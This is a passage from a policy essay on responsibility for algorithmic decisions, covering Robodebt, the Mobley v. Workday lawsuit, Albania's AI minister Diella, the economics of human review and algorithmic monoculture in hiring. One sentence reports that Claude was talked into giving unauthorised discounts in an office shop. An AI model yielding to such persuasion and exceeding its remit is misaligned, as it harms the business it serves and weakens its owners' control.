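Assigning blame proved much harder. The royal commission referred the six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, it said that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that repeated inquiries would be oppressive. It later did investigate, and in March 2026 it announced that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when officials devised the scheme.

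Neither official is likely to face a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that an anti-corruption commission can force witnesses to answer, but prosecutors can't then use those answers against them. The commission concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that a court would accept. Getting a full explanation therefore made punishment harder, a trade-off any inquiry with such powers has to make. The title of Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) quotes the reaction of a woman whose bank account the welfare agency had emptied of $11,500 without warning.

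It is also unclear how much has changed. The anti-corruption commission believes reforms to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman should prevent the same kind of deception. But the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, warned in November 2026 that Australia could repeat the scandal, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). The centre pointed to a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it may not correct the result. A bill introduced in September 2026 would make agencies tell people when a system has decided their case, explain the reasons and offer a review.

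Robodebt is therefore stronger evidence for Thompson's problem than for a responsibility gap. People misled one another, and a human organisation failed to stop them. The software made this worse by removing the staff who would have seen the mistake in individual cases and by letting the department pursue far more people than it could have by hand.

### Suing the vendor: Mobley v. Workday

When a private employer uses a model it bought, the question is often whether the employer or the vendor should answer for the harm. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's recruitment software. All of them turned him down, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend, and he concluded that no person had read his application. In February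 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

American discrimination law applies to employers and to their agents, meaning those who act on their behalf. Mobley argues that Workday became the employers' agent when they let its software screen applicants. Workday replies that it only supplies software. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed Mobley's theory to go forward because he had plausibly claimed that employers handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, and she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

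On 22 June 2026 the judge refused most of Workday's latest request to dismiss the case. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law survived, including one that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday had objected that California's law shouldn't protect a Texan applying for a job in Texas. The plaintiffs say the rejections come from California because Workday designs, trains and runs the system from its headquarters there. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the court found this argument sufficient at this stage. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

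If the theory succeeds, the law will treat the software much as it would treat a firm of human recruiters that screened applicants for the same employers. The employers could still be liable for a screening method with unjustified discriminatory effects, even if they meant no harm. If the theory fails, an applicant in Mobley's position would have to sue each employer separately, without knowing how any of them had set up the software. The vendor is also the only party that can correct the model for everyone.

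One drawback of the theory is that a vendor that fears liability may forbid employers to adjust its product, or charge them for the risk. The problem of many hands also returns if customers can change the settings, because a court then has to work out whether the model or the settings caused the harm.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government presented the absence of a human decision-maker as an advantage. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced Diella, an AI system, as minister for public procurement. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes his reasons, including that Diella doesn't sleep, needs no pay and has no personal interests. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that Rama promised Diella would award every public contract and make tenders completely free of corruption, but that his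 government gave no details of how people would supervise it.

A supplier can't bribe a program, but it can still bribe the people who write the tender requirements, configure the software or decide which documents the program sees. *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026) reported that, by Diella's first anniversary, the state agency that built it was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The allegations are unproven.

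Diella may also have decided very little. MIR Online noted that officials would not leave procurement entirely to it. An undated notice from MIA, the government's media agency, gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement (*Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*). Albania has therefore not yet tested whether an AI system reduces corruption.

Albania has tested something close to List's transfer of responsibility. The decree that appointed the government made Rama himself responsible for Diella's creation and operation, so there is a person to blame. But that does little to help a company that loses a tender find out whether the winner cheated. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders will be able to check the whole process by hand, page by page.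 If he keeps that promise, being able to check the process will help those bidders more than any minister would, human or AI.

### Whether the delegate has to be punishable

Deterrence is meant to make somebody take care, and an owner who expects to pay for the harm a model does has a reason to take care, even though the model does not fear punishment. This weakens a common argument for human delegates, which is that a supervisor who breaks the law may lose a job or go to prison.

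Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses borrowers and costs them $100,000 a year. Testing it properly would cost $30,000 and reduce the harm to $40,000. If the lender has to pay for all the harm, testing saves it $60,000 in compensation, so it will test. Now suppose only one victim in five finds out and claims. The lender then expects to pay $20,000 without testing and $8,000 with it. The saving of $12,000 doesn't cover the cost, so it won't test. A court can restore the full incentive by raising the payment:

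payment per claim = harm ÷ probability that the lender has to pay

In 1998, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out a rule for punitive damages: if only one victim in five makes a claim, each claimant should receive five times the harm they suffered. The rule works the same way whether a loan officer or a model makes the wrong decisions. But fewer than one in 500 of UnitedHealth's patients reportedly appealed against refusals of care, and no court would award 500 times the harm. Where victims rarely complain, a regulator has to look for the errors itself.

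Punishing the owner also fails if the owner can't pay. A small company with $50,000 in assets has little reason to prevent a loss of $5 million, which is why List wants insurance or financial guarantees. Punishment may also fail if the owner didn't order the harm and couldn't easily have prevented it, as with pricing programs that learn to collude. An owner who expects to profit even after paying will carry on. An employee might refuse to take part for fear of prison, a deterrent that doesn't work on a model.

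However, a company can correct a model without relying on fear of punishment. Once engineers find the fault, they can remove it from every copy, whereas dismissing one prejudiced supervisor may only teach the others to hide their prejudice. If a private company owns the model, can pay for the harm, and its victims can find out what happened, being able to punish the company is probably enough.

Making the organisation pay compensation is less likely to be enough for a public agency than for a company. Taxpayers, including some of the victims, paid the compensation for Robodebt. Some officials were fined or demoted after disciplinary proceedings, but none had to pay the compensation, and the department couldn't go bankrupt or lose its customers to a rival. An agency that delegates decisions to a machine therefore needs a named official who can stop the machine and who will face personal consequences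 for hiding what it does.

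## Deciding whether a person must decide or review

An agency can make an official responsible for its software even if that official never looks at a case. Many people think this isn't enough. They believe anyone subject to an important decision has a right to have a person make it, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. That is a moral claim, so making the software more accurate isn't enough to refute it. A weaker demand is that a person review the machine's decisions, and the case for it depends mostly on whether reviewers correct more mistakes than they add.

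### Arguments for a human decision

Some people object that a machine decision fails to respect the individual, because a predictive model gives a benefits claimant the answer that fits past claimants with the same recorded details. Reuben Binns argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that justice can require judging a case on its own merits instead of generalising from others, and that only people can do this. The philosopher Lisa Herzog makes a similar point in *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), drawing on Hannah Arendt. She argues that an algorithm treats people as "whats", collections of data such as age and past purchases, and not as "whos", and that more data only sorts them into finer categories.

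But people generalise too. A supervisor who decides after a twenty-minute conversation that an applicant is reliable is comparing him with people she has met before. Her real advantage is that she can consider a fact nobody planned for, as a caseworker could have done for the amputee whose form recorded no foot problems. Language models have narrowed this advantage, since they can read a letter that explains the amputation.

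Herzog's main argument is that automating decisions can take away occasions for people to act together. Arendt valued occasions when people meet as equals, exchange opinions and sometimes begin something new, and Herzog thinks these arise at work as well as in politics. She imagines a team of welfare officials who lose their daily meeting because software now assigns the cases. The software may do this well, but the officials lose a chance to discuss whether they are pursuing the right goals. Each such change seems harmless by itself. Herzog expects junior staff and users of public services to bear the losses, while executives keep their meetings.

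This is a reason to keep some decisions open to discussion, but not to have a person decide every case. Herzog is happy for algorithms to take over repetitive tasks with settled goals. She discusses the legal scholar Danielle Citron's distinction between rules, which fix the outcome in advance, and standards, which leave an official to judge the facts. "Deduct 50 cents for each dollar earned" is a rule, and "pay more in cases of exceptional hardship" is a standard. Citron thinks agencies should not automate decisions that call for a standard. Herzog agrees but adds that we should also ask whether officials would use their discretion well, and whether a varied group would judge better than one official.

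Part of Herzog's case is out of date. She wrote in 2021 that it makes no sense to try to convince an algorithm, so people can only try to game it, but a claimant can now argue with a language model. A model that can be persuaded by good arguments may also be open to manipulation, as Claude was when staff talked it into giving discounts in Anthropic's office shop.

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) argues that because governments can force people to comply, their procedures are legitimate only if people can understand and take part in them, however good the results. Danaher adapted the argument from David Estlund's objection that knowing better than other people doesn't give experts the authority to rule them. He feared that complex algorithms would leave people subject to decisions they could neither understand nor influence. He doubted that resisting such systems or learning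 to live with them would work without sacrificing other things we value.

Danaher's argument is a stronger objection to decisions that people can't understand or take part in than to machines as such. A program that applies published rules enacted by an elected parliament may be more legitimate than a caseworker who follows unwritten habits.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to have a person decide. He concludes that none of the interests it might protect, including accuracy, participation, reasons and individual treatment, justifies it. Machines can be more accurate than officials, and officials often give poor reasons or little attention. Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that about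 ten in every hundred borrowers given a 10% risk of default do default. Huq uses the phrase more broadly, for a system that also meets proper standards on discrimination and privacy.

His reply is convincing for a claimant who wants the correct payment under the existing rules. It helps less if the rules are wrong, because a well-calibrated forecast of the wrong outcome is no use to her. The victims of Robodebt needed somebody who could see that averaging their income was a mistake and had the authority to stop it for everyone. The arguments for a human decision therefore best support having a person who hears objections and can change the rule, but who doesn't have to decide each case.

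### Public agencies, private firms and markets

Legitimacy matters most when the state decides, because a claimant can't go to another agency. A private employer doesn't need the public's authority to reject an applicant. The argument from respect still applies to hiring, because an employer is judging a particular person. But a supervisor who skims forty applications during a lunch break shows the applicants little respect. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, most applicants chose the AI interviewer when they could.

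The line between public and private isn't always sharp. When UnitedHealth's subsidiary refused elderly patients further care, they could hardly change insurer in the middle of their treatment, so they were in much the same position as people claiming public benefits and had as strong a case for a hearing.

Nobody gets a hearing in a market. A driver who can't afford petrol can't appeal the price, and no petrol station owes her a reason for it. Few people find this disrespectful, partly because every driver sees the same price. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman counted the impersonality of markets as a protection, because people who buy bread don't know the race or politics of the farmer who grew the wheat. Drivers therefore don't lose a hearing when a program sets a posted price. But if a landlord's software charges one tenant more because of what it has inferred about her,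 the landlord is judging her individually, and she has a stronger claim to put her side to a person.

### Why a more reliable model can make people careless

Many organisations compromise by having a person and a machine work on the same decision. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask which should have the final say. Their answer depends on how hard the person will work.

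Suppose the call-centre company has one vacancy. The best applicant is worth 100 to the company, and the supervisor's own favourite is worth 90. The supervisor's chance of finding her favourite equals her effort, so an effort of 60% gives her a 60% chance, and each extra bit of effort is more tiring than the last. A model finds the best applicant with probability E and otherwise finds nobody. If both fail, the company leaves the post empty, which is worth 0.

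If the model has the final say, the supervisor's work matters only when the model finds nobody, which has a probability of 1 − E. With a simple cost of effort that Athey and colleagues use, she reduces her effort to exactly 1 − E. The company can then expect

value = 100E + 90(1 − E)²

The first term is the model's contribution. The second is the supervisor's, and it contains a square because she contributes only when the model fails and she succeeds.

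If the supervisor has the final say, she works harder, because the company will hire her favourite whenever she finds him. Suppose the model's choice is worth half as much to her as her own. Her effort is then 1 − E/2, and the company gets

value = 90(1 − E/2) + 100E × E/2

| Model finds the best applicant | Value if the model has the final say | Value if the supervisor has the final say |
|---|---|---|
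| Never (no model) | 90 | 90 |
| 20% of the time | 77.6 | 83 |
| 40% of the time | 72.4 | 80 |
| 80% of the time | 83.6 | 86 |
| 95% of the time | 95.2 | 92.4 |

The company does worse with a model that succeeds 80% of the time than with no model, whoever has the final say, because the supervisor makes so much less effort. If the company had to use a model, it would prefer one that succeeds 20% of the time to one that succeeds 40%. Only the most reliable model in the table is worth having, and the company should let that model decide.

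Athey and colleagues describe two ways an organisation might exploit this. It could use a model less reliable than the best available, so that staff know they still have to work. It could also leave the final say with staff and use a model biased towards choices they dislike. The supervisor would then search harder to avoid getting the model's candidate.

These results hold only if the supervisor's effort falls sharply as the model improves. If the company could check her effort or pay her for it, a better model would be much less likely to do harm. The basic version of the theory also assumes the model never recommends the wrong person, so the supervisor fills gaps but doesn't have to catch mistakes.

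Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found the predicted effect among professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 of them to assess job applications with the help of an algorithm, and varied the algorithm's quality. Recruiters who knew they had the better algorithm spent less time on each application and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with a worse one. But the recruiters were doing a task set by a researcher and would not have to work with the people they chose.

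### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can do harm even without becoming careless. Suppose a welfare agency's model decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 20 of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions. The number of errors is now

50 − 20 + 0.03 × 950 = 58.5

The reviewer can point to 20 claimants she helped, but the agency would have made fewer mistakes without her. If p is the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that she corrects and s the share of correct decisions that she spoils, review reduces errors only when

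p × c > (1 − p) × s

Here the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.0285. The reviewer would break even if she spoiled about 2.1% of the correct decisions instead of 3%, if she corrected 57% of the mistakes instead of 40%, or if the model were worse and got about 7% of claims wrong. A reviewer who was useful with the agency's first model may therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if she works exactly as well as before.

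The agency can often do better by sending her fewer cases. Suppose the model marks 100 claims as uncertain, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. At the same rates, she corrects 12 errors and wrongly changes 2.1 correct decisions, which leaves 40.1 errors. Appeals also direct attention to doubtful cases, but only when people file them.

Reviewing every claim can still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects are worse than the ones she adds. If the 20 mistakes she corrects are wrongful refusals and the 28.5 she adds are payments to people who don't qualify, review is worthwhile as long as a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment, and many people would say it is.

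Experiments suggest that the unfavourable case is common. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI system, and to do worse than the system alone when it was better. As models improve, more reviewers will be checking systems that are better at the task than they are.

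In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and can't reliably tell which is which. Green thinks such policies can make matters worse by making a faulty system look safe. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before adopting it.

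Obvious remedies for over-reliance on automation help only in part. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues put people in a simulated cockpit with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Crews of two did no better than people working alone. Training made participants less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid but no more likely to notice a problem it had missed.

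Reviewers do better when they have information the model doesn't use. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child welfare agency where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff who took calls about possible neglect were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had also heard the caller's account. But extra information isn't always enough. The recruiters who overruled job tests after interviewing applicants usually made worse choices.

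An employer or agency can test its reviewers by mixing into their work some decisions it already knows to be right or wrong, then counting how many wrong ones they correct and how many right ones they change to wrong ones. Airport security tests its staff similarly, by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Such tests also keep reviewers alert, because they know some mistakes are certain to appear.

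The supply of good reviewers may shrink over time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people learn to check work by first doing it themselves, so firms that automate junior jobs stop training their future reviewers. This prediction comes from a theoretical model, but an agency that no longer has caseworkers will eventually have to rely on reviewers who have never decided a claim.

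### Reviewers who take the blame

An organisation may want a reviewer even if she catches no errors, because she can be blamed when the system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the people who supervise automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The supervisors, however, protect the system and its makers, by taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

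In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who according to the police had been streaming a television show, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. They did not charge Uber, which had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The driver neglected her job, but the job was to watch a machine that nearly always worked, and Athey and colleagues would expect people to put in less effort under those conditions.

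A benefits reviewer who has two minutes for each case looks responsible because she signs the decision, but the managers who set her workload and chose the model had more control over the result. If the agency wants her to answer for mistakes, it has to give her the time and information to find them and the power to overturn the decision.

### Laws that require a person

European law comes closest to a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the cases of contracts and consent, people can still contest the decision, give their point of view and demand that a human intervene.

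The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it held that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant credit.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance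 but raise privacy concerns*). The existing article applies in the meantime.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems but doesn't give individuals a right to a human decision. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and the Act specifically mentions the danger of relying on them too much. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the right training and authority, but nobody has to check each decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU adopted a delay on 29 June, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The new date for these uses is 2 December 2027, according to The National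 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI built into regulated products has until August 2028.

California has chosen a much narrower rule. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the governor vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 but signed a revised one on 30 September 2026. That law, *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, they can use its result only if a person corroborates it. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, doesn't cover hiring, and sets a penalty of $500 per violation.

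The Californian reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse's scanner wrongly recorded that an employee was idle for an hour, the reviewer could find the idle hour in the scanner's records and confirm the dismissal. The employer may also use other evidence, such as interviews with witnesses, but the law doesn't require it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines review more strictly. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. People can request such a review after an unfavourable decision about work, housing, credit, insurance or health care, among other things, but the company must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act also covers individual price differences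 that are likely to limit someone's access to these things. It does not cover petrol prices or a rent that is the same for every tenant.

A law that applies only when no person is really involved in a decision gives firms a reason to involve someone. According to The National Law Review's comparison of state laws, California's new privacy regulations, for example, apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's act applies whenever technology "materially influences" a decision. An employer in Colorado therefore can't avoid the act by adding a reviewer.

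Colorado's act covers decisions about public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law says the act doesn't apply to state and local governments. The act therefore gives people no right to human review of decisions by these agencies, where the argument for such a right is strongest. Older law gives claimants some protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. That protection applies whether a caseworker or a computer made the decision.

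Colorado's rules are still changing. An August 2026 draft required an independent reviewer and barred the system from helping to review its own decisions, according to Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026), but the state revised the draft in October. xAI had challenged an earlier version of the act in court, and an order in that case temporarily prevents the attorney general from enforcing the new version, so enforcement may start after January, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

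None of these four laws expressly requires an organisation to show that its reviewers correct more mistakes than they add, so the agency whose reviewer raised its errors from 50 to 58.5 could comply with all of them.

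## Checking whether many institutions would share the same errors

A supervisor who wrongly rejects an applicant usually keeps them out of only one job, because the next employer has a different supervisor. If both employers use the same model, both may reject the applicant for the same bad reason. Computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many institutions decide with the same model, or with models that make the same errors. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everybody plants the same crop. Critics mainly fear systemic rejection, in which every institution a person applies to rejects them.

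### The basic case

Suppose the same people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects 70% of them. If the decisions are independent, all three employers reject 0.7³ = 34.3% of the applicants. If the employers all use one model with one cutoff, they all reject the same 70%. The total number of acceptances is the same either way, but with the shared model they all go to 30% of the applicants, while independent decisions spread them over 65.7%.

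Many of those rejections will be correct, so it's more useful to count the mistakes. Suppose each of the three employers wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of suitable applicants will be rejected by all three, compared with 20% if the employers share a model.

Human employers don't make fully independent errors either. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents. Someone with a strong accent may therefore be underrated at one company after another, even if none of them uses software to make hiring decisions.

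### How a more accurate model can lead to worse hires

A shared model can also harm the employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that each firm can gain by switching to a more accurate shared model, but if they all switch, they can all end up with worse recruits.

Suppose two firms each have one vacancy, and three people apply. Two are equally strong and one is weak. Chance decides which firm chooses first, and each firm hires the person it ranks highest among those still available. A firm's own method ranks the weak applicant first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The shared model is more accurate. It never ranks him first, and it ranks him second 55% of the time and last 45%. Each firm's chance of hiring him is then as follows:

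| | Other firm uses its own method | Other firm uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own method | 26% | 30% |
| Firm uses the shared model | 11% | 27.5% |

When both firms use their own methods, the firm that chooses first hires the weak applicant 20% of the time. He is still available to the second firm 80% of the time, and it then prefers him to the remaining strong applicant 40% of the time, so it hires him 32% of the time. The average across the two firms is 26%. When both use the shared model, the first firm never hires him, but the second hires him whenever the model ranks him second, which happens 55% of the time. The average is then 27.5%.

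Each of the two firms makes better hires with the shared model, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, both do slightly worse than they did with their own, less accurate methods, because the second firm no longer evaluates the applicants independently. Their combined hires would be best if only one firm used the model.

The loss in this example is small, and later research suggests that such losses usually are. Hedden and Raghavan report a proof that, in a broader version of the model, the best possible hires are worth at most twice, and usually much less than twice, what firms get when each chooses its method freely. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture in this kind of market doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. These results concern total welfare, so they don't measure the harm to a person whom every employer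 rejects.

### When an arbitrary rule wrongs someone

Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. Suppose an employer's model rejects everyone from a small college because the few graduates in its training data happened to do badly. The employer is hiring inefficiently, but it has no duty to applicants to hire efficiently. Rejecting people for their race, by contrast, is wrong even if only one employer does it.

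If the whole industry uses the model, those graduates lose access to a kind of work. Creel and Hellman think so large a harm needs a justification, and a rule that doesn't even help employers has none. Helping employers provides some justification, though perhaps not enough. The wrong is greater when more employers use the rule and when the opportunity matters more, so a bad rule for mortgages is worse than one for cinema discounts. A model can treat men and women, or Black and white applicants, equally on average and still exclude the same individuals at every institution that uses it.

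### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Institutions that buy AI models from different vendors may still share the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked at questions that both got wrong. On average, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, though, so people taking the same test would presumably share mistakes too.

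Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all 20 had used the same model, 75% would have got none. Random choice is an extreme comparison because some résumés fitted the job so badly that every employer should have rejected them. The newest models in this test date from late 2024. If more accurate models still tend to agree more, current models may share even more of their errors.

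Some of the agreement seems to come from the further training developers give a language model after it has learned from human writing. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from ten developers before and after this further training. Each model chose which of two invented applicants to interview, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The share excluded rose from 5.6% before the further training to 17.3% after it.

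Most of this increase reflects agreement about something other than race, sex or age, probably qualifications. That may be an improvement, since an applicant with a much better rival should lose whichever model decides. The differences between groups are more worrying, because the applications were otherwise the same. After further training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, and eight of the ten models became less favourable to older people. Human employers discriminate very unevenly, so an older applicant who meets one prejudiced employer can hope that the next is different. However, Bone and colleagues used short invented profiles and models small enough to run on a single chip, so the systems employers buy may behave differently.

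### Real applicants and the chance baseline

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses real hiring recommendations from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 of the client's current employees played, and the model then either recommended each applicant or didn't. The data run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers. The models did not recommend about 42% of applications, and employers probably rejected most of those without reading them.

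The data contain very few examples of the basic case, in which the same model assesses an applicant at two companies, even though companies shared 42 of the models. Nearly all the evidence therefore concerns different models from one vendor, which relied largely on the same record of how an applicant had played.

Some applicants would fail everywhere by bad luck even if the models had nothing in common. To allow for this, the researchers calculated a chance baseline by multiplying the jobs' actual rejection rates. For three jobs that reject 60%, 50% and 20% of applicants, the baseline is

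0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 6%

If 10% of the people who apply for all three jobs fail at all three, the decisions agree more than chance would predict.

Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If each job had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' baseline uses each job's actual rejection rate, and the share of people rejected for every job they applied for exceeded that baseline at every number of applications.

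An excess over the baseline doesn't prove that the models share errors. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and three recruiters, working independently, each reject 20% of the strong ones and 80% of the weak ones. Each recruiter rejects half the applicants, so the baseline is 0.5³ = 12.5%. But the share rejected by all three is (0.2³ + 0.8³) / 2 = 26%. The recruiters' errors are independent, and the excess arises only because each can partly tell strong applicants from weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they could not tell how much of the excess they found came from shared errors and how much from shared good judgment.

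Bommasani and colleagues tried to settle this by applying the same calculation to the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues sent to large American companies. Systemic rejection closely matched the baseline. They take this as a sign that the excess may be specific to centralised screening by algorithm. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues deliberately made their applicants about equally qualified, which removes the main reason independent recruiters would reject the same people.

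Software allows a test that nobody could run on recruiters. The researchers had pymetrics put 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for 495 jobs. In a simulation limited to jobs connected by shared applicants, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models had been independent.

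The study also found racial gaps that did not appear in the vendor's overall figures. American regulators usually look more closely when a group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. The overall figures passed this test, but about 11% of individual jobs failed it for Black applicants, and those jobs received 26% of the applications from Black applicants.

### Whether more people end up without a job

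The basic case assumes that each employer accepts everyone above a fixed score, however many vacancies it has. Hedden and Raghavan object that employers have a roughly fixed number of jobs to fill. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that started the debate.)

Suppose the three employers have 30 jobs each and the same 100 people apply to all of them. With a shared model, all three employers want the same 30 people first, but each person can take only one job. The employers then go down the list until they have filled all 90 jobs, which leaves ten people without one. With three separate models, ten people also end up without a job, though not the same ten.

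Applicants may even gain on average when employers share a model. In the example, the top 90 people can each get offers from all three employers, and if their preferences are evenly split, each can take their first choice. With separate models, many would have an offer only from an employer they like less. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg proved a general version of this for large markets. In simulations by Kim and colleagues with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, those who found work also got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model.

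The shared model also reduced the advantage of applying to many jobs, which favours people with time and money. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job when employers shared a model, but about seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

All this assumes that employers fill their vacancies. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that firms with the same scores tend to interview the same people. If ten firms can interview one person each and all choose the top scorer, at most one of them will hire anybody. In their model, firms that take their rivals' choices into account spread their interviews across more applicants, and the number of hires comes close to the maximum possible. To do this, a firm has to know how many others are interviewing each applicant. Learning this from its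 own records could take hundreds of observations, so the hiring platform would have to publish it.

The objection is also weaker for decisions without a fixed number of places. If every bank's model wrongly rates someone as too risky, the banks may make fewer loans and put the money into government bonds instead. Hedden and Raghavan think lending resembles hiring because banks have a limited amount to lend, but banks don't have to lend all of it.

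Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the danger that nobody discovers the model's mistakes. If every employer avoids people with gaps in their work history, no employer will learn that many of them would have stayed in the job. The selective-labels problem then affects a whole industry. If employers used separate models, some employer would probably hire a few of these people and find out.

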